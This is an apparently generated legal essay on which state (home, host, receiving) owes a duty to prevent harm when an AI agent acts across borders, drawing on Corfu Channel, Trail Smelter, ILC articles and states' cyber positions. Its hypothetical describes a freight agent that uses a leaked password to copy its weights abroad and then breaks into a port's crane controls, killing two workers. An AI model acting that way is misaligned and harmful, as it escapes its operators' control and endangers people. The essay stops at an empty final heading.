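# Which state must prevent harm when an autonomous AI system runs across borders

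## What does it mean for a state to owe a duty of prevention?

In international law, a duty of prevention is a state's obligation to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its authority from seriously harming other states. Governments have argued over it since the nineteenth century, in disputes about warships, sea mines, factory fumes and polluted rivers. A minefield or a chimney stays in one place, so it is usually clear which state had the duty. An autonomous AI system can have its developer in one country, its computers in another and its victims in a third, and a copy may appear in a fourth, so each government involved can argue that the duty was another's.

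### How an AI system comes to run across borders

Developers train a modern AI model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust billions of numerical settings, over weeks or months, until the model performs well. The finished settings, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The model can run on different chips from those that trained it, and the developer may own neither set. Many developers rent servers from cloud companies, in whatever countries offer the right price, electricity supply or closeness to customers.

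An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes such agents as able to reach outside systems through software interfaces and to write and run their own code. An agent on a server in one country can therefore log in to a computer in another without any person or object crossing the border. The model's weights are a file, so they can cross borders too. The developer may publish them, a thief may steal them, or an agent with enough access may send them to another machine and start a copy there.

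Suppose a company based in an invented country, Arland, trains an AI agent to book and reroute sea freight. The company runs it on rented servers in Belmark. The agent loses access to a tool it needs, finds a leaked password, copies its weights to a university's computers in Corvia and starts a second copy there. Nobody at the company told it to do this. The copy carries on with the freight job. To move its cargo up the queue, it breaks into the control system of a port in Dunmar and switches off the safety limits on the cranes. A container falls, two dockworkers die, and the port stays shut for nine days.

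Arland is the home state, where the developer is incorporated or directs its work. Belmark is the host state, which contains the servers that the developer or its customers use to run the system. Corvia is the receiving state, where copies of the system run although the developer never placed them there. Dunmar is the injured state.

### A state's own act and a state's failure to prevent

Dunmar might try to treat the break-in as some government's own act, which lawyers call attribution. International law attributes to a state what its officials and agencies do, and what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction. Had Arland's navy sent the agent into the port, attribution would be straightforward. But the agent was a private company's freight product that did something it wasn't meant to do, and no government ordered the break-in. Just Security treats the actions of AI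 agents in general as not directly attributable to a state. That is usually right for a private company's system, but it is too broad as a general rule, because a state is responsible for an agent its ministry runs, as it would be for any other tool the ministry used.

Dunmar's more promising complaint is that a government should have prevented the harm and did not. The wrong is then the government's own omission (it passed no law, inspected nothing, ignored a warning), and the company's conduct remains private. States can bear responsibility in this way for private conduct that is not attributed to them. Oyarzábal (2026) made this point in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, addressed to his colleagues on the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law.

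Switzerland accepted responsibility on this basis in 1986, after chemicals from the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. No one claimed that the government had released the chemicals, but it acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission adds that when private firms run the dangerous activity, the state must set up and apply a suitable regulatory framework but need not involve itself in operations.

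### Corfu Channel: the minefield that Albania must have known about

In the Corfu Channel case, the leading judgment on failure to prevent, nobody identified who had laid the mines that two British destroyers struck. On 22 October 1946 the destroyers and two British cruisers sailed north through the channel, which runs between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy had swept it for mines in 1944, checked it again in early 1945, and considered it safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters off the Bay of Saranda, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. Britain's claim listed 44 dead and 42 injured; IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) gives 45 dead. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 recently laid mines in the channel, in an operation whose legality was later disputed.

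The two governments took the matter to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Britain made several arguments for Albania's guilt. It barely pressed the claim that Albania had laid the mines itself, since Albania owned only a few launches and motor boats. It argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen crews load mines at the port of Šibenik a few days before. In *Corfu Channel case, Judgment of April 9th, 1949* (1949), the judges found that this evidence fell short of the certainty required for so grave a charge. The identity of the minelayers remained unknown. Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

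The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew or ought to have known of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps the victim from collecting direct evidence, the victim may rely more on inference, so long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Some of the evidence that Albania knew about the mines came from its own behaviour. It had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when one of its batteries fired towards two British cruisers, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep, it protested about the minesweepers but never about the mines. It opened no inquiry, whereas Greece had appointed a commission at once. The rest of the evidence concerned what could be seen and heard from the coast. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore,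 and the International Court of Justice's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts watched a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long from a look-out post at a monastery. They heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and could follow it by eye to about 1,900 metres.

The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. They found that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge, and that this knowledge obliged it to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. They based this obligation partly on a principle that lawyers have quoted ever since, that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania had time to warn the ships even if the mines were laid only the night before. A look-out reported the ships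 at about one o'clock and the first mine exploded shortly before three, but nobody sent a warning.

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions for the duty from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must be able to prevent or reduce it. The court later applied similar reasoning to Iran, which had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran and its staff from militants.

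The judgment against Albania would help a state injured by software, such as Dunmar, because it would not have to establish who or what started the copy. Proving that the other government knew about the copy would be harder. The court could infer Albania's knowledge because the minelayers had to spend two hours in view of sentries. A program on a university's computers looks from outside much like any other program, and a government that doesn't monitor those computers leaves little evidence of what it knew.

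### The no-harm rule, from Trail Smelter to Pulp Mills

The duty of prevention has another root in the no-harm rule, which grew out of a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted south into the American state of Washington and did damage there. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in the territory of another. *Transboundary harm*, a page by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes this passage. Although smelting ore was lawful, the tribunal held that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct met Canada's international obligations.

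Governments extended the rule from fumes to all environmental damage in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992. In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the rule was part of international law. The International Law Commission set out the details in its 2001 articles, which states have not turned into a treaty. Article 3 requires the "state of origin" to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders or at least to minimise the risk of it. The state of origin is the state in whose territory the hazardous activity takes place, or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it.

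Argentina relied on the same principle against Uruguay in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), an International Court of Justice case about mills on a river the two countries share. The court treated prevention as a customary rule, which binds states without a treaty, and traced it to the diligence that a state owes in its own territory. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) rely on that judgment when they apply international law to AI. They keep the no-harm rule separate from the Corfu Channel rule because the two apply under different conditions.

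The Corfu Channel rule covers only acts contrary to another state's rights, including those committed by private persons. The no-harm rule also covers lawful activities, such as smelting ore or training an AI freight agent. A state harmed by an agent's accidental malfunction would therefore find the no-harm rule easier to invoke.

In exchange, that state has to show harm of a certain gravity, which the Corfu Channel rule does not require. The International Law Commission set the threshold at "significant" harm, which must be more than detectable and open to objective measurement but need not be serious or substantial. Two deaths and a closed port would meet it, but a defaced website almost certainly would not. The threshold also depends on probability. A high chance of significant harm qualifies, as does a low chance of disaster, but a very low chance of merely significant harm does not.

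The Commission also limited its articles to physical consequences, mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, so a corrupted bank ledger would fall outside them. Even the falling container is arguably excluded, because the Commission wanted the activity itself to have a physical quality that causes the harm, and running software barely has one. Coco and Dias answer that the limit was a practical choice for one project and that states have recognised some non-physical harm, such as anxiety over possible nuclear damage. The Tallinn Manual, a study of international law in cyberspace, likewise does not require physical damage, according to CCDCOE. These are scholars' readings, which states need not share.

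Finally, the rules differ in what the state has to know. Under Corfu Channel, the duty depends on whether the state knew, or should have known, of the act itself, which in that case was the laying of mines in the channel. Under the no-harm rule, it depends on whether a properly informed observer would have seen a risk, even if the operator noticed nothing. A safe activity can also become risky. The International Law Commission gives the example of a sound reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that new science may reveal a weakness in old materials.

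Coco and Dias conclude that the mere existence of a risk can trigger the duty. The Commission's commentary is somewhat narrower. It applies the duty only if the state knows or should have known that the activity carries a risk of significant harm, and the state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. However, the state must keep looking for dangerous activities, because the duty includes taking measures to identify them.

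### Due diligence and constructive knowledge

Both rules judge a state by due diligence, a standard of care that requires reasonable effort but not success. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, about warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, was an early and influential test of this standard. Britain argued that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted diligence proportionate to the stakes. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. A government with no AI statute therefore cannot defend itself merely by saying it had no power to act.

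For hazardous activities, the International Law Commission described the standard as the care expected of a good government. Such a government informs itself about the risk, adopts policies and laws against it, enforces them and keeps up with technological change. The greater the hazard, the more care it owes. The Commission expected more of rich and well-organised states than of poor ones, but it expected every state to exercise some vigilance and monitoring.

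Lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is a principle, an obligation in its own right or a standard attached to other obligations. The Commission took up the question as a separate topic in 2025. UNIDIR notes that the practical conditions are the same on any of these readings: the state has power over the source of the risk, and it knows of the risk or anticipates it.

The point at which a careless state breaks the law matters more for AI. CCDCOE describes liability for cross-border harm as independent of fault, so even a careful state might have to pay. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the no-harm rule only after the harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate the victim. Both views are hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Ridings, who leads the Commission's work on due diligence,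 writes in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) that the judges treated the failure to exercise due diligence as itself the wrongful act, including a failure to regulate private emitters. Ridings observes that they also called the standard "stringent" without explaining what that adds to an ordinary one. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, but if its reasoning extends to software, a government that never examined dangerous agents could be in breach before any of them caused harm.

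Constructive knowledge means what a state should have known, even if it did not. A government that did not know can therefore still be at fault if a reasonably vigilant one would have found out. This differs from the inference in Corfu Channel, where the judges concluded from indirect evidence that Albania did know. How far constructive knowledge reaches is unsettled. In July 2026, Oyarzábal urged the Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely, and suggested that better technical means increase what a state should know.

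Coco and Dias argue that AI systems are known to fail in situations they weren't trained for, so a state that lets companies use a system in such situations should have known that harm might follow. In their example, companies use face recognition on ethnic groups abroad whom the system wasn't trained to recognise. The argument is persuasive for a narrow tool but probably too broad for a general-purpose agent, since almost any real job takes the agent beyond its training in some respect. Every government would then have constructive knowledge of nearly every accident. The judges in Corfu Channel refused to presume knowledge from control of territory alone, and presuming it because AI is generally unreliable would be almost as broad. The argument is stronger where a government had access to specific signs of danger, such as a test in which the agent copied itself, a report of an earlier break-in,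 or a warning from another state.

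## What ties a state to an activity: territory, jurisdiction or control?

A government's knowledge and care matter only if it has some tie to the activity that caused the harm. Nobody would blame Iceland for failing to inspect a smelter in British Columbia. In the freight case, three governments have some tie: Arland through the company, Belmark through the rented servers, and Corvia through the university's computers. Whether a tie is strong enough depends on which legal test applies, and lawyers use several, some with confusingly similar names.

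The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, although they cover only physical consequences, which makes them hard to apply to software. Under article 2(d), a state is the state of origin if the activities "are planned or are carried out" in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control.

### Territory

The International Law Commission treated territory as the dominant criterion. If a hazardous activity takes place on a state's territory, that is conclusive evidence that the state has jurisdiction over it, and its claim prevails over any other state's. Earlier instruments, such as the Stockholm Declaration, referred only to "jurisdiction or control". In a June 2001 draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) traced the addition of "territory" to possible uncertainty in the law about how far a state may exercise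 jurisdiction abroad. The final version omits this explanation, but the worry was reasonable, because governments often argue about their powers over foreign subsidiaries and hardly ever about their power over a factory on their own soil.

Under this test, Belmark is the state of origin for the agent on the rented servers, and Corvia is for the copy on the university's computers. The Commission allowed an exception for a foreign ship passing through a state's coastal waters, where the flag state has the duty instead. No general rule makes a similar exception for a foreign company's rented servers.

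The result looks harsh for Corvia, which never invited the copy, and for Belmark, which may know nothing about the agent except how much electricity it uses. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the articles to completion as the Commission's special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that developing countries made a similar complaint during the drafting. The complaint grew out of the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The leak did its damage inside India, but an American company, Union Carbide, controlled the plant. Developing countries asked why a state should answer for risks that a foreign multinational manages and that the state cannot assess.

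Pemmaraju's predecessor, Julio Barbosa, proposed in 1989 that a state should owe the duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" that the activity was taking place. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise, and many developing countries objected again. The final definition of the state of origin does not require knowledge. A state that did not know about an activity can therefore still be its state of origin, though its ignorance can help it when a court asks what risks it should have foreseen and what care it owed. Belmark is in much the same position as India was, with the machinery on its soil and the expertise in a foreign company's offices.

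### "Planned or carried out"

Under one reading of Article 2(d), a single activity can have two states of origin. In Arland, the freight company's engineers designed the agent, chose its tools and decided to release it. The agent then ran in Belmark. If the place of planning counts, Arland is a state of origin because the planning happened on its territory, and Dunmar does not need to argue about Arland's powers abroad.

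Arland could reasonably reply that the word "planned" may only start the duty earlier. When the Commission explained the definition, it mentioned only the state where the activities "are carried out", and it gave no example of an activity planned in one country and carried out in another. Much of its work concerned the authorisation of dangerous projects, and a government has to examine a dam before it is built. On that reading, the duty falls on the state where the dam will stand, even if it was designed elsewhere. The grammar of article 2(d) supports Dunmar and the purpose of the articles supports Arland, so a court could rule for either.

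Even winning this point might not be enough for Dunmar. The company planned to run a freight agent in Belmark, and nobody planned a copy in Corvia. To connect Arland to the crane accident, Dunmar would have to describe the activity broadly, as developing and releasing an agent that can copy itself. Arland would describe it narrowly, as running one copy on one university's computers. The articles contain no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

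The Commission refused to attach a list of dangerous activities because it thought that, outside fields such as nuclear power, risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. Arland could cite this in support of the narrow description, because the same model might be harmless if another company operated it. But the manner of operation also includes the agent's tools, permissions and safeguards, which the company chose in Arland.

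### Authority to make rules and authority to enforce them

The Commission used "jurisdiction" to cover activities outside a state's territory over which international law still gives the state authority. Its main example is a ship on the high seas, which is under its flag state's authority, and it also mentions activities in outer space. Servers on a ship or a satellite would raise the same issue. For the freight agent, the more useful link is the company's nationality. Arland may make laws for the companies it incorporates, including laws about what they do in other countries.

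Making a rule and enforcing it abroad are different powers, however. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. But it held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. Arland's parliament may therefore forbid the company to run self-copying agents anywhere in the world, and Arland's courts may fine the company at home if it disobeys, but Arland's police may not enter a data centre in Belmark and disconnect the servers. Whether they may log in from Arland and delete files is more contested, but Belmark could reasonably object to that too.

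A duty to prevent harm does not remove this limit. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the main human rights treaty of the Americas, stated in 2017 that environmental and human rights obligations do not excuse a state from the rule against intervening in another state. It added that other states' territorial rights generally limit a state's jurisdiction abroad. So Dunmar can complain that Arland failed to use the powers it had at home, but not that Arland failed to raid the university in Corvia.

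The Commission did not specify which kind of authority makes a state the state of origin. It acknowledged that questions of jurisdiction are complex and sometimes the core of a dispute, but it did not try to settle them. If authority to make rules is enough, Arland is tied to everything its company does in Belmark, but if the state must also be able to enforce its rules where the activity takes place, Arland is tied only to what happens in its own territory.

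For the original agent, the difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because the company's managers and bank accounts are in Arland and its engineers can switch off the servers in Belmark from their desks. An order given in Arland takes effect in Belmark within minutes. The difference is large for the copy, because the company has no account on the university's computers. Arland still has authority over the company, but no order it gives the company's engineers will stop the copy.

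Belmark's territorial claim does not necessarily release Arland from the duty to prevent harm. The Commission gave priority to territory where jurisdictions compete, but it also expected states with concurrent jurisdiction to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly.

### Control as power in fact

The Commission added "control" to cover states that hold power without a legal right to it. It took the idea from a dispute about what is now Namibia. South Africa had administered the territory since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations. It stayed after the United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and after the Security Council declared its presence illegal in 1970.

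In its advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (1971) found that South Africa had to withdraw from the territory. South Africa had lost its title, but the court held that it still had obligations towards other states while it went on governing there. The court based liability on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". Otherwise an occupier could use the illegality of its own occupation as a defence.

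The Commission defined control as jurisdiction in fact without jurisdiction in law, and gave unlawful intervention, occupation and annexation as examples. If Arland's army occupied the part of Corvia where the university stands, Arland would have the duty to prevent harm from the copy. Without an occupation or something like it, the test adds little to the freight case, because the Commission had in mind a state that displaces another state's authority. A freight company with the administrator's password controls a computer in the everyday sense, but it doesn't displace a state's authority.

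A harder case is a state that takes over foreign computers for a few hours. Suppose Arland's cyber agency breaks into the university's network to hunt for the copy and locks out the Corvian administrators while it works. The June 2001 draft had a paragraph on short-lived control. Under it, the intervening state would have to meet the obligations of prevention if the territorial state could show that the intervening state had effectively ousted it. The final commentary omits that paragraph, so Corvia would have to argue that a remote takeover is an "unlawful intervention", a phrase the Commission kept but probably did not write with computers in mind.

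Neither version covers a program that locks everyone out. If the copy changed the university's passwords, Corvia would lose actual power over those machines, but no other state would gain it. Corvia would remain the territorial state and could still send someone to unplug them.

### Control over the source of the harm, or over its victim

The main human rights treaties oblige a state to protect people within its "jurisdiction". Human rights courts disagree about what kind of control brings a person within a state's jurisdiction when an activity inside that state injures them in another. The dockworkers' families can bring a human rights claim against Arland only if the dockworkers were within its jurisdiction.

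The Inter-American Court decided in favour of such victims in its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17. Colombia had asked about damage to the marine environment of the Caribbean. It proposed that a regional treaty on marine pollution should create a zone in which every member state had jurisdiction for human rights purposes. The Court rejected this proposal because jurisdiction depends on a state's authority or effective control over people, not on a geographical boundary. It also stressed that jurisdiction outside a state's territory is exceptional and that courts should interpret it restrictively.

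The judges nevertheless held that when harm crosses a border, its victims are under the jurisdiction of the state of origin, provided that a causal link connects the act in that state's territory to the violation of their rights. They reasoned that the state of origin has effective control over the activity and can stop it from doing harm, while the victims' own government usually cannot. They also relied on the treaty's history. An early draft had protected people "in their territory and subject to their jurisdiction", but the conference that adopted the treaty in 1969 removed the reference to territory. Finally, they argued that a state should not allow activities that prevent its neighbours from protecting their own people.

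Four years later the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of independent experts, adopted this test in *Sacchi*, a complaint by a group of children about greenhouse gas emissions. It considered Argentina's emissions to be under Argentina's effective control because Argentina could regulate the activities that caused them and enforce its regulations. The Committee also required that the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Argentina could have, since it had signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. No country was excused because many others had also contributed to climate change. The children still lost because they had not first tried the national courts, according to University College Cork's *Case Law Database*.

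The European Court of Human Rights rejected control over the source of harm as a basis for jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). The applicants were young people living in Portugal who blamed all 33 states for their part in climate change. The court accepted that states have ultimate control over the activities that produce emissions on their territory, that those emissions have some causal connection with harm abroad, and that climate change is an existential problem. It still found that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants.

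The judges' main reason was that the European Convention on Human Rights requires control over the person. The applicants had proposed control over a person's "Convention interests", such as life and health, but the judges found no support for this in their case law outside cases where state agents deliberately kill someone. They also feared that almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could come within the jurisdiction of any member state, and that no government could predict to whom it owed obligations. They thought this would have turned the Convention into a global climate treaty. They did not think a refusal would leave victims unprotected, since each state remains answerable for its own share of the problem.

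The court considered OC-23/17 and *Sacchi* and declined to follow them, because both rest on a notion of jurisdiction that its case law does not recognise. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German forum for legal debate, calls the outcome odd. A state may fully control the source of the harm, and general international law may even treat the harmful conduct as the state's own, yet the state has no jurisdiction under the Convention because it does not control the victims.

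The worry about unlimited reach is weaker for the crane accident than for climate change. The judges emphasised that emissions come from housing, transport and farming everywhere, and that courts cannot trace a particular harm to particular installations. The accident at Dunmar's port involved one company, one copy and one set of computers, and good logs could connect them. A popular agent with hundreds of millions of users would revive some of the worry. But the requirement of control over the person does not depend on how easily a court can trace the harm. No official in Arland had the dockworkers in custody or in gunshot range, so the dockworkers' families would probably fail in the European court even with perfect logs.

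That defeat would not bar Dunmar's own claim as a state. The European judges noted that the 2001 articles mainly govern relations between states and distinguish the activity, which falls within one state's jurisdiction, from its effects, which fall within another's. The duty of prevention attaches to the activity, so the Inter-American approach, which identifies the state that was able to stop the activity, is the better guide to which government should have acted.

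That approach widens the circle of people who can complain, but it still requires an act in the state's territory or under its jurisdiction. For Arland, the relevant acts would be the company's decisions on design and release. Those decisions would have to be causally linked to the harm through a leaked password, a copy of the agent that nobody ordered and a break-in at the port. If the *Sacchi* test applied, such an accident would also have to have been foreseeable to Arland. A laboratory report of the agent copying itself would make foreseeability much easier to prove.

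### Capacity to influence

The International Court of Justice went further than any of these tests in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica, outside Serbia's territory. The court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its obligation to prevent it (Palassis 2017).

The judges asked how far Serbia could effectively influence the people who were likely to commit genocide or were already committing it, not whether it had jurisdiction over Srebrenica. The answer depended on the state's distance from the events, its political and other links with the perpetrators, and what international law allowed it to do. Serbia's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence than any other state had. Its duty to prevent genocide began when it learned,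 or should have learned, of a serious risk. Because the duty was to try, Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed.

If the same test applied to AI agents, many more governments would have duties. Arland would have to use whatever influence it had over the copy in Corvia, for instance by making the company hand over the agent's technical details and help the university remove it. A fifth country might have a duty too, because the cloud provider or the chip maker was based there, or just because Corvia's government listened to it.

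The judges tried to prevent this kind of extension by stating that they were determining only the scope of the duty in the Genocide Convention, where states' promise to prevent genocide does not mention territory. The Geneva Conventions on the laws of war contain a similarly open promise to "ensure respect" for their rules. This promise is widely read as obliging states to put pressure on other countries that break the rules, for example by withholding weapons. Something like the influence test therefore exists beyond genocide, but it rests on specific treaty language about exceptionally grave wrongs.

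No such language covers an ordinary software accident, and the 2001 articles list only territory, jurisdiction and control. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that France's practical ability to bring its nationals home from camps in north-eastern Syria did not alone place them under French jurisdiction for their complaint of ill-treatment. For now, the capacity to influence an activity is a poor argument for giving a state the duty to prevent harm, though it is a better measure of how much to expect from a state that already has that duty.

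### Effective control and attribution

The law of attribution also uses the term "effective control", but with a much stricter meaning, to decide whether private conduct counts as a state's own act. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the United States directed or enforced the operations in which they occurred. The court later applied the same standard to the Srebrenica massacre. It found that Serbia had enough influence over the Bosnian Serb forces to be obliged to try to prevent the massacre, but not enough control for the massacre to count as Serbia's own act.

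The threshold for attribution is high because meeting it makes the state itself the wrongdoer. For the freight agent, Dunmar would have to show that some government instructed the company to break into the port, or directed the break-in. Passing laws for the company, licensing it or inspecting it would not be nearly enough. Yet in *Sacchi* the power to pass and enforce laws was enough for "effective control" over emissions. A government could therefore have effective control of an activity for the purposes of prevention but not attribution. If a court confused the two, Arland's lawyers could defeat a claim about poor regulation by proving that no minister had ordered the attack.

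Applied to the freight case, the tests give these results:

| Test | Home state (Arland) | Host state (Belmark) | Receiving state (Corvia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes for design and release; for the running agent, only if the place of planning counts | Yes, for the agent on the rented servers | Yes, for the copy |
| Authority to make rules | Yes, over the company's conduct at home and abroad | Yes, over the data centre and its customers | Yes, over the university and its computers |
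| Authority to enforce rules | Only at home, through orders to the company | Yes, on its own soil | Yes, on its own soil |
| Control as power in fact | Only if it occupies the place or takes over the machines | Adds nothing to territory | Adds nothing to territory |
| Control over the source of the harm | Arguable, if the company's decisions caused foreseeable harm | Yes for the original agent, but the link to the crane accident is weaker | Yes for the copy, if the harm was foreseeable |
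| Control over the victim | No | No | No |
| Capacity to influence, if it applied beyond genocide | Yes, through the company's knowledge of the agent | Some, through its records of what the agent did | Yes, directly |
| Effective control for attribution | No, unless a government body directed the break-in | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |

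## Do states accept this duty for harm done through software?

All the tests for tying a state to an activity assume that the duty to prevent harm applies to software. Many governments accept that it does, but the United States, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, does not accept a general legal obligation of this kind. The no-harm rule is also harder to apply to software because the International Law Commission confined its articles on prevention to physical consequences.

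### The limit to physical consequences

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) requires a physical link between an activity and its effects abroad. The harm must arise from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law", not from "an intervening policy decision". The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that its contents explode by accident, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war.

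The freight agent fits neither half of this example well. Arland would compare the break-in to the use of the weapons, since something had to select the port as a target. Dunmar would compare it to the accidental explosion, since no government decided on the break-in. The agent's tendency to break in came from its training, much as the danger of a shell comes from its filling. Dunmar's comparison is better, but a court would still have to accept that a tendency in software is a physical quality.

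The customary no-harm rule may be wider than the Commission's articles. Coco and Dias support a wider rule by citing a 1983 report in which Robert Quentin-Baxter, then the Commission's special rapporteur, denied any intention to confine the topic to ecological questions. Costa Rica cites the same report. But the passage goes on to mention "activities involving the physical uses of territory", so it is evidence against limiting the rule to environmental harm but gives little support for extending it to software.

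Coco and Dias count both anxiety over nuclear damage and revenue lost when a boundary is drawn as non-physical harm. The nuclear example shows that the harm may be intangible, but the activity behind it was physical. Two treaties they mention come closer to software because they deal with signals, though each binds only its parties and covers a narrow subject. A 1936 convention obliges its parties to prevent broadcasts that incite war or spread falsehoods likely to damage international understanding. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union obliges members to keep electrical apparatus from disrupting telecommunications in other member states.

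Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) applies the duty to state-sponsored cyber attacks such as the one on Sony Pictures in 2014, which wiped more than a hundred terabytes of data. Following the jurist Xue Hanqin, Walton counts intangible economic damage as harm and requires a close causal link that need not be physical. Two governments have taken a similar view. Norway stated in 2021 that the duty covers hazardous activities of any kind, and therefore cyber operations. Costa Rica stated in 2023 that it covers non-physical harm done through computers, including disinformation that injures individuals. These statements are some evidence of a wider rule, but two governments are far too few to establish general practice.

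A state injured by software can rely on the Corfu Channel rule, which protects other states' rights and is not limited to physical consequences. Most governments that accept a duty in cyberspace also rely on that rule.

### What governments have said about cyberspace

The United Nations has an agreed but voluntary text on the subject. In 2015 a group of government experts adopted norm 13(c), under which states should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts" committed through information and communications technologies (ICTs). A later expert group explained in 2021 that states are expected to take reasonable steps, within their capacity, to end activity already under way.

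The norm's wording fits an AI accident poorly. It refers to internationally wrongful acts, which generally only states can commit, and no state committed the break-in at Dunmar's port. Under paragraph 28(e) of the same 2015 report, states should try to keep non-state actors from using their territory for such acts. This still presupposes an actor, and it is unclear who that would be when a program copies itself without instructions.

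Governments have also published their own views of the law, which CCDCOE's *Due diligence* collects. These are the main positions:

| Government | Date | Is there a binding duty in cyberspace? | Conditions or remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | Yes, an obligation in its own right | The state knew or should have known; the consequences are serious but need not be physical |
| France | 2019 | Yes, a customary obligation | Covers wrongful acts using ICTs, including those of non-state actors |
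| Finland | 2020 | Yes | Covers knowing use of territory for activities that seriously harm other states |
| Germany | 2021 | Yes | Covers knowing use of territory for acts contrary to other states' rights |
| Norway | 2021 | Yes, a customary obligation | The state knew or should have known; the consequences are serious |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes, under both the Corfu Channel and no-harm rules | The no-harm rule includes non-physical harm |
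| African Union | 2024 | Yes, in combination with other rules | The state knew or should have known; its capacity counts |
| Austria | 2024 | Yes | The state must at least inform the injured state |
| Canada | 2022 | Undecided | Expects a state that knows of significant harm to act |
| China | 2021 | Unclear | States "shall" not knowingly allow certain uses of their territory |
| Israel | 2020 | No, not at present | Prefers voluntary cooperation |
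| New Zealand | 2020 | Not yet convinced | Any duty should require actual knowledge |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | No, state practice is insufficient | Encourages practicable steps against harmful activity |
| United States | 2021 | No general obligation identified | A state that receives notice "must" take reasonable steps |

States that accept the duty disagree over whether they must prevent harmful activity or only stop it. Norway says a state must end an operation that it knows or should know about, but finds no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Estonia's 2021 statement also focuses on stopping activity that has already begun. Ireland went further in 2023, accepting a preventive duty where a state knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation. Austria expects every state to have a minimum government capacity in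 this field, and Costa Rica gives cybercrime laws and an emergency response team as examples of diligence.

These governments' statements would support a demand that Corvia remove a copy it knew about. They would give much less support to a complaint that Arland never made the company test the agent, because none of the governments discusses testing before release. That complaint matters more if testing would have prevented the accident.

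A second difficulty is that many of the statements were written with human attackers in mind. Canada and New Zealand refer to "malicious" activity, Switzerland gives hackers as its example, and Ireland's preventive duty depends on someone's intent. The freight agent was trying to move cargo, not to harm the port. The Dutch and Finnish statements are easier to apply because they don't require a human attacker. The Dutch statement covers cyber activities that merely use "items or networks" in a state's territory, as well as those by persons there. Finland's covers any activity that causes serious harm, "whether using ICTs or otherwise".

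Most supporters of the duty accept that it can apply when a state should have known of the harm, even if it did not (constructive knowledge). Austria and the African Union refuse to presume this knowledge from territorial control alone, as the International Court of Justice also refused to do in Corfu Channel. Norway explains that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing something new and sophisticated. A copy of a commercial AI model running among a university's other programs might not look like malware. Norway, Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic reject a duty to monitor all networks.

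### Why some governments doubt the duty

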